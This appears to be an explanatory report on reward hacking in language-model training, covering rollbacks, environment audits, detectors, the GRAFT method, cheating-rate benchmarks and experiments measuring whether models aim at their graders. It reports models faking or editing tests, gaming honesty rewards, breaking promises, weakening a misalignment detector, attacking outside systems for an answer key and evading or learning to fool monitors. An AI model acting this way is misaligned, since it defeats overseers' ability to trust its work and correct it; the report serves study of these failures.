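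OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its stored test sets gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because user approval was also part of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users and released it, which it now calls the wrong decision.

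The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over concerns like those the expert testers raised, even when the quantitative results are good. Its explanation of the cause is plausible but includes no experiment separating the effect of the user ratings from that of the other changes.

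### Fixing the task or the grader

The most reliable repair is to remove the opportunity for reward hacking. In the number game, the developer can ignore the test that the model returns and check the answer with a separate test. Returning a fake test then won't increase the model's reward, however long training continues.

If the reward is at fault, the developer has to correct it and also clean up whatever it has already influenced. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against it in the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

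Replacing a grader can create new ways to exploit the reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then planted a hidden behaviour in each target and gave a pass-or-fail reward, but the auditor learned to state conclusions it hadn't established.

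It took three attempts to find a reward that held up. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better than what was tried before. Half of the training also used targets with nothing to find, because the auditor raised too many false alarms without them. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

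Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If the model learns a bad habit, they can go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared. In February 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, discarding three days of reinforcement learning.

The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks where no prompt mentioned one. Anthropic traced this to other environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The model also kept adding disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Caveats take little effort to write, and if a grader doesn't penalize needless ones, adding more can only help the score. Anthropic changed the environments before resuming training, because the model would otherwise probably have learned the same habits again.

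The rollback dealt with two habits people had noticed, but the wider problem was that Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to judge each flag, and staff couldn't fix faults as fast as they appeared. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software they run on, made rewards and environments follow a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before models could train on it again.

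During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Audits of public task collections found faults in a larger share, more than half of the tasks. Anthropic's environments may be better, or its monitors may miss more, but the standards differ too much to tell.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic suspects that the clean-up prevented more serious incidents, and that the faults it missed contributed to some incidents that summer, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. To test the link between faulty environments and bad behaviour, Anthropic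 trained a separate model on hackable environments.

### When the detector is part of the reward

Penalizing the policy whenever a detector flags cheating is quicker than going back to fix the task, but it trains the policy against the detector as well as the task. The policy can then raise its reward by no longer cheating or by cheating in ways the detector misses.

Ward and colleagues built a tiny example in which a model answers simple questions and a faulty reward adds 0.1 if the answer contains "actually", "indeed" or one of two similar words. The detector flags all four words except "indeed". The last column includes an illustrative penalty of 0.5 for flagged answers.

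| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Faulty reward | Flagged? | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

The penalty makes "actually" a bad choice, but "indeed" still gets more reward than the plain answer. A larger penalty wouldn't change that, because it never applies to "indeed". When Ward and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty, the model consistently used "indeed". Discarding the flagged attempts instead of penalising them has much the same effect, since the undetected hacks stay in the training data and still get more reward than honest answers.

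The same thing happened in the number game, where the detector could recognise fake tests but not two other tricks. With a penalty, the model stopped faking tests and the detector's count of cheating fell to zero, but on about 26% of attempts the model removed the check that each number is used only once. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025), which found that training against a monitor can produce models that keep misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't catch. It points out that a monitor that is useful early in training may therefore become ineffective later.

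These results don't show that penalties always backfire, because Ward and colleagues chose settings in which they do and didn't measure how often that happens in practice. A penalty should be safe if the detector catches every form of the behaviour, but developers rarely know that it does.

Developers can instead keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to alert people. Many monitor a model's written reasoning for this purpose, since a model that plans to cheat often writes down the plan. This works only if the reasoning never affects the reward. Otherwise, the model may learn to leave such plans out of its reasoning.

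Anthropic tried to keep models' reasoning hidden from the reward and failed more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and a separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Redwood believes Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason. The accidents still make the reasoning weaker evidence of what a model intended.

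Redwood Research suggests having someone inspect 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. This check would miss an error that affected 8% of episodes only about once in 4,000 times. It would miss the smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, about 99% of the time. A better test for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in many stored attempts and see whether the reward changes. Anthropic's new specification for environments includes safeguards against a repeat.

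### Confining what the model learns

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector to decide where in the network the model learns, without letting it affect the reward. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), published in October 2026, freezes the original model and adds two groups of new neurons throughout the network, one to keep and one to delete later.

The model makes its attempts with both groups switched on and receives the full reward even for hacks. If the detector flags an attempt, only the group marked for deletion learns from it, at double strength. Both groups learn from all other attempts. A flag never lowers the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding one. The model also trains on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat, with only the group that will remain switched on, so that it can work without the other. After training, the developer deletes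 the group marked for deletion.

In the number game, the model faked its test on up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even with the tricks that the detector couldn't recognise, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the cheat-proof problems than before training. A control model with the same extra neurons, but in which both groups of neurons learned from every attempt, still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the routing accounted for much of the reduction. GRAFT also left less cheating than inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards.

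It is less clear why unflagged hacks also disappear. In the number game, fake tests already earned the full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding other hacks. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of six toy environments the model used undetectable hacks throughout training, and GRAFT still suppressed them. Perhaps the neurons marked for deletion learn a general tendency to cheat and then learn the unflagged hacks too, but the researchers say their evidence for this is weak.

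The method often leaves the model worse at the intended task than a penalty would, because some useful skills end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. If the model starts cheating on every attempt, it produces no honest successes to learn from. In two of the toy environments, leaving out the extra practice reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero.

The experiments are also small. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, single answers rather than long tasks, and simple rule-based detectors. Another test trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate coding transcripts, half of which contained cheating. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT-trained model never did, whereas a model trained only on the honest transcripts cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods had low rates of cheating and GRAFT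 had no clear advantage. With one run per method and only 99 tasks, these results are promising but don't yet justify relying on GRAFT in a large training run.

### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often finished models cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of the rates below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

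| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train on them. The differences between models are far too large to be noise, and the rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. But everything that went into a model affects its rate, so we can't tell from the rates which repair worked.

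Cheating rates also depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran somewhat older models on hacking exercises, 475 times each. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower rates in Gray Swan's test could mean that newer models cheat less or that its tasks are less likely to prompt cheating. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training methods matter more.

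Reward hacking rates measured in agents working alone may also underestimate the rates in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated on their own usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When that cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

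## What a model trained on reward comes to pursue

Cheating rates measure what a model does, but not what it is trying to achieve. A model that rewrites its tests may have learned a trick that works on coding tasks, or it may aim at whatever its grader will approve. The difference matters when the grader changes or when nobody is grading.

The reward and the critic's forecast of it are part of training, and an assistant answering the public normally runs without either. The trained model still has a disposition, which is what it tends to bring about, including in situations that didn't come up in training. The reward shapes that disposition, but what the model tends to bring about may differ from what was rewarded.

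The program that checks its draft before submitting it, for a return of 1.6, may do so out of habit, because it aims for correct answers, or because it expects the grader to give checked answers a higher reward. If its attempts look the same in each case, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour one motive over another.

### Why reward need not become a goal

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that many people misunderstand what reward does to an agent. In PPO and similar methods, a training step changes the network's weights θ by roughly

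Δθ = η A ∇ ln π(a|s)

where η is the step size and A the advantage of the action taken. The reward enters only through A, which determines how strongly the step reinforces or weakens the computations behind the action. Nothing in the formula gives the network a desire for reward, or even the idea of it.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The network is processing trash and bins at those moments, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out that the button changes its weights, but nothing it has learned makes pressing the button attractive. Pressing it would also train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing trash, which a robot that aims to clear trash has reason to avoid.

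Turner argues that policies selected for earning high reward need not want reward. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks largely determined which goals carried over.

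Unlike the coin agent, a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepted in 2025 that this undermines one of his arguments, that an agent wouldn't think about reward early enough for training to reinforce such thoughts. He now considers reward a more likely goal than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce that goal spontaneously.

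He also thinks that people read too much into reward hacking. A model that hardcodes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. In an experiment that gradually nudged a Claude model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

### Why a model might aim at its grader

The opposing argument is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, whereas most habits help on only a few. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it does not is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

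A simpler calculation shows how such a line could arise. Suppose that on each task the model uses a habit specific to that task in 10% of attempts and reasons about the grader in 0.1%. Both always succeed, and everything else fails. If the policy has one adjustable number for each approach, each task reinforces its own habit 100 times as strongly as reasoning about the grader, because the habit occurs 100 times as often. But each habit is reinforced on only one task, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced on all of them. With more than 100 tasks, reasoning about the grader therefore grows faster than the habits and eventually displaces them. If it starts out ten times rarer, ten times as many tasks are needed for this to happen.

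This assumes that what the model learns about graders on one task transfers fully to the others, and that no other general strategy does as well. An intention to do what the user wants would also apply to every task, and would earn just as much reward where the grader rewards exactly that. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

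The two positions make different predictions:

| Situation | If training left habits or task goals | If the model aims at its grader |
|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour follows the new belief |
| The grader and the user want different things | The grader's wishes carry no special weight | The model sides with the grader |
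| No grader is in view | The trained behaviour continues | Behaviour becomes hard to predict |

Turner's claim concerns a model that would take reward without completing the task. Højmark and colleagues use *reward-seeking* more broadly, for a model that represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This includes a model that seeks approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. A reward-seeker in their sense is therefore not necessarily a counterexample to Turner's claim.

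### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the first two predictions by changing what models believed about their graders. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may think it is being tested. When a prompt said that the grader and the users preferred different coding styles, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and wrote its code in the users' style.

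The researchers instead trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides, written as though certain claims about a grader were true. About 4,600 documents supported each set of claims. The documents described what a grader or another party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

Changing one belief at a time didn't work, because a change to one belief could affect others. In a preliminary test, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from documents that European law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt a grader's preferences because it assumes users share them.

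To rule this out, they put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of a model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers' shorter account, defines the measure as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

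Here rate_f is how often a copy's output has the feature, and the brackets show what that copy believes. For example, Python code can build a list with a comprehension, which is a compact expression, or with a longer loop. If the copy whose grader likes comprehensions uses them in 80% of programs, and the other copy uses them in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model whose output depends on neither party's preferences should have a gap near zero, and one that follows the other party's preferences should have a negative gap.

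The difference in rates can't grow much when a feature is already very common or very rare, so the main analysis uses the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead. In the example, this is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2.

### What happened during o3's training

The researchers applied this to several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They used three coding style choices (comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling) and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the simple alternative explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better, which should have widened all the gaps.

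Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't complete the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts. The last column is the first copy's odds of breaking its promise divided by the second copy's.

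| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so believing that graders reward completion barely changed its behaviour. Believing that they reward honesty made it keep its promise nine times in ten, which would not have happened if it had a fixed habit of breaking promises. A second honesty test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, gave similar results.

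On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty makes any model somewhat more honest. Because this would affect both copies, the gap between their rates is more informative than either rate alone.

These results support the view that training can make a model aim to satisfy its grader, at least on such tasks. They don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, because a model that seeks approval for some further purpose would behave the same way. They also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

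### Does the gap measure what it should?

Nobody knows what an ordinary model is aiming at, so the researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they had reason to know. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had been trained to flatter.

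A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had separately trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had trained similarly, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly. The method therefore distinguishes strong reward hackers from ordinary models. But reward hacking isn't the same as reward-seeking, because a model can learn to skip difficult tests without considering who grades them. The 33-point gap also suggests that the unmodified model already favoured graders to some degree.

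Each result holds only for the kind of task tested, and the upward trend in o3's run was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs while working, which would make the measured gap too small. The researchers matched the two sets of documents for length, variety and tone, but the sets may still differ in some unnoticed way that favours one party.

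The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect. One possible reason, based on the calculation about diverse tasks, is that Olmo's training was too narrow for reasoning about graders to be useful. But the study was a project for a short course, and Olmo may also have absorbed the beliefs less well.

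Evidence from other methods agrees with the o3 results. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the graders in 39–42%. In one example selected by the researchers, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence of what a model pursues, though, because "to get a high reward" may just be a loose way of saying "to do this well".

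Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a remark in the model's reasoning, because it shows that the representation helped the model earn reward.

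### When hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that allowed such cheating. According to The Decoder, the model produced, for example, a weakened version of a tool for detecting misaligned models.

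The researchers then tried to repair the model with ordinary RLHF, which only partly worked. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when programming, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Neither side of the dispute predicts this result. A model that sought only its grader's approval would have had no reason to weaken the tool unless it thought the grader wanted that, and learning only a narrow coding trick wouldn't have affected the tool. A more likely explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating it knows to be wrong reinforces a general willingness to do wrong along with the particular cheat.

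*Inoculation prompting* is based on this idea. The training prompt allows reward hacking, so a model that cheats isn't disobeying. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained this way still learned to cheat but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. When the prompt strictly forbids cheating, a model that cheats is rewarded for disobeying. According to The Decoder, such prompts made sabotage and lying more likely.

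The result supports Turner's more general point that reward alone doesn't set a model's goals. The same cheats earned the same reward, yet changing a few sentences in the prompt changed what else the model learned. Developers can use inoculation to limit the damage from hacks they have failed to prevent, but it doesn't remove the hacks. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can still lead to unwanted generalisation.

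Good behaviour learned in one setting may also carry over to others. OpenAI built realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. When it added a small amount of this material to reinforcement learning, it found some evidence that this happens.

### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a larger experiment, prompted by its audit of faulty environments. The company trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable, to approximate training by a developer who had made little effort to prevent hacking.

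The resulting model would take long series of harmful actions to satisfy a grader or get a high score. In simulated security tests based on the real incidents of that summer, it attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The checkpoint before this training never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model also sometimes tried to get around the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. Its written reasoning showed a strong wish to please the grader.

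When there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour that would have earned a higher score, the model appeared aligned. Anthropic found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. In the earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, by contrast, misbehaviour spread to tasks where it would not have earned a higher score. The two experiments used different models, environments and tests, so the reason for the different results isn't clear.

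One would expect this from a model that aims at its grader within each task. It also comes closer than the o3 results to contradicting Turner, because the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Turner has said he would be proved wrong by a model from ordinary reinforcement learning that chooses higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Anthropic's model meets part of that description. But Anthropic picked its environments because they were hackable, and the model's willingness to tamper in some tests doesn't show that it reliably prefers reward.

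The experiment makes reward hacking a plausible contributor to the real incidents but doesn't establish that it caused them. Anthropic investigated the incidents separately and could not find a single root cause. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. A model that behaves well unless it sees a score to win would be hard to catch with ordinary behavioural tests, so Anthropic added a security exercise that has no legitimate solution.

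### Tracing a trait to the pressure behind it

Comparing checkpoints can show that reasoning about graders has become more common, but not why. *Trait Selection Decomposition* is a mathematical framework for quantifying the pressures behind such a change. Apollo Research published it in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and on models of different sizes.

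An example separate from their framework shows why the distinction matters. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts contain reasoning about the grader, and these receive an average reward of 0.6 while the others receive 0.5. If training reweights attempts by e^(r/β), as in the formula for the KL penalty, then at β = 1 the share of these attempts rises to about 10.9%. This makes it look as though reasoning about the grader increases reward.

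Suppose a grader gives long answers a reward of 0.7 and short ones 0.4, whether or not the model reasoned about the grader. If two thirds of the attempts with such reasoning are long, but only one third of the others are, the average rewards are 0.6 with the reasoning and 0.5 without it. The reasoning adds nothing to the reward and becomes more common only because it tends to occur in long answers. Penalising it would leave the grader's bias towards length in place, whereas correcting that bias would remove the pressure towards the reasoning.

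## Deciding where to spend on evaluation

Building a good grader costs money, and so does correcting a biased one. Developers spend much of this money before training starts, when they hire people to compare answers, write criteria and build tasks. Their work establishes how much each outcome is worth, and training reuses it many times. For example, a reward model fitted to 30,000 comparisons can score millions of answers. This makes evaluation an investment, but one that loses value over time. A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers people compared, and the policy learns almost nothing from a task it nearly always passes.

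### The cost of finding out what outcomes are worth

Economic models of decisions usually assume that people know how much they would value each outcome and are unsure only which one will happen. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, drop this assumption. They use *judgment* to mean discovering the payoff of each action in each state of the world, and *reward function engineering* to mean setting such payoffs for a machine.

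Their later chapter, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A model can predict how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. But the bank also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and by approving a thief, and it can't get those numbers from a fraud forecast. In the same way, the critic in reinforcement learning makes forecasts, while the reward determines how much each outcome is worth.

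The chapter's basic model has two states of the world and two actions. Suppose the states are equally likely and the safe action always pays 6. The risky action pays either 10 or 0 in each state, with even odds, and the decision-maker doesn't know which until they work it out. Without any information, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision-maker plays safe and gets 6. A perfect forecast of the state doesn't help by itself, because the risky action is worth 5 on average in each state. Knowing the payoffs but not the state raises the average to 7, because the risky action pays 10 in both states a quarter of the time. With both the payoffs and the forecast, the average is 8.

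So the forecast is worth nothing to someone who doesn't know the payoffs and 1 to someone who does. Knowing the payoffs is worth 1 without the forecast and 2 with it. Agrawal and colleagues show that prediction and judgement complement each other as long as judgement isn't too difficult. If this also holds in training, working out what models should be trained to do becomes more worthwhile as the models improve.

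The chapter also assumes that only people can supply judgement, and that they have to work out each payoff separately. That was reasonable in 2019, but reward models have since turned part of judgement into a prediction problem. People still have to make the original judgements, and make more when the outputs change.

Some judgement also comes from experience. In the 2018 paper, using an AI system helps people discover payoffs they didn't know. For example, the designers of OpenAI's boat-racing agent discovered the flaw in their reward only when they watched the agent play. A sensible budget therefore covers watching what a policy does as well as specifying the reward in advance.

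### Why every reward has gaps

However much a developer spends, the reward will leave something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with a problem economists and lawyers have studied for decades. No real contract specifies what each party owes in every possible situation. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete but leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in a reward are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

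The reasons for the gaps matter when setting a budget because money helps with some reasons more than others. The left and middle columns below follow their comparison, and the right column adds what a developer could buy.

| Why a contract has a gap | The same gap in a reward | What spending can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The designer didn't foresee a side effect | Pay for trial runs and for people who try to cheat the grader |
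| Covering it would cost more than it is worth | Writing another criterion takes too much expert time | Make drafting cheaper, or accept the gap |
| A court couldn't verify what happened | No available method can train on the outcome that matters | Fund better graders, or reward the measurable part less |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The developer expects to revise the reward | Keep part of the budget for later |

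Economists have a well-known argument for weakening the reward for the part of a task that is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test practice and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car's reward for speed may likewise have to be weaker than the designer could make it, because the reward for cooperating with other drivers is much less reliable. Measuring one part of a task more accurately can therefore make the overall result worse if the developer also gives that part more weight.

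People manage with incomplete contracts because other institutions, such as courts and shared customs, fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later someone puts a vase in its path. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A person paid by the box will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because they know they might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and they would probably feel guilty.

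Those customs depend so much on context that writing them into the reward would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, breaking the vase may be fine, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead expect that AI systems will need a way to consult a community's norms in new situations.

Language models now have some of this ability, since their training text includes a great deal about what people expect of each other. But a model can know a norm and still break it. The model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. A person who did this would have to answer to a court or an employer, but only a grader judged the model's actions. A judge guided by written principles can fill some gaps as a court would, but it can only penalise damage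 that appears in the material it reviews.

### Comparing the investments

Human evaluators, reward models and environments have different cost structures, and they fail in different ways.

| | Human evaluators | Reward model | Environment and its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | Low: recruiting, instructions, a screening test | Thousands to millions of comparisons, plus training | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per task, plus the surroundings |
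| Cost of one more judgement | High: minutes or hours of someone's time | Almost nothing | Computing power to run the attempt and its checks |
| Coverage | Whatever a person can assess in the time allowed | Outputs similar to those people compared | Only the tasks that somebody built |
| Durability | People can judge new kinds of output, but their old labels go out of date | Wears out as the policy moves away from its data | A task lasts until the model nearly always passes, and its surroundings can hold new ones |
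| Typical error | Approving what looks right | Overrating a feature such as length | Passing wrong attempts or failing right ones |

Expert time is expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. A developer that hires through a supplier pays more than the expert receives. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, passes on about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. At that ratio, a developer would pay $600 an hour for an attorney who receives $400, or $100 for a ten-minute judgement.

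Suppose a training run produces 96,000 legal answers. Having attorneys grade them all would cost $9.6 million. If 5,000 comparisons are enough to fit a reward model, they cost $500,000, or about $5.20 per answer graded. If the reward model becomes less reliable during training and the developer has to buy 1,000 new comparisons after every 24,000 answers, three updates bring the total to $800,000, or about $8.30 per answer. That is 60% more, but still far cheaper than having attorneys grade every answer.

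Human graders are worth paying for when there are few answers to grade or when each mistake has serious consequences. A developer who needs 500 reliable grades to decide whether to release a model would pay $50,000 for them, a tenth of the cost of the comparisons for the reward model. The developer could also use those grades to check the reward model.

### What tasks and environments cost

In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex programming tasks cost as much as $20,000. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. A $300,000 copy adds $6,000 to the cost of each task if 50 tasks share it, and $600 if 500 tasks do.

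Prices in China look similar. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the country's data companies, a record of a user's behavior in an application costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A record of every operation in a whole piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500).

Buyers who want a task to themselves pay about four to five times as much, according to two founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed. For $500,000, a developer could buy 1,000 shared tasks at $500 each, or 200 to 250 exclusive ones. Sharing is apparently common. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays reports that suppliers may reuse environments and offer standard datasets to several buyers. Sharing spreads the cost of building a task over several developers, but it also means they all train on any faults in the task.

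The performance gain from a given sum is harder to determine. Mercor trained an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks it had specialists prepare, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the prices above, the training tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. The result comes from the company that sells the tasks, and it doesn't show what the same money would have achieved on something else.

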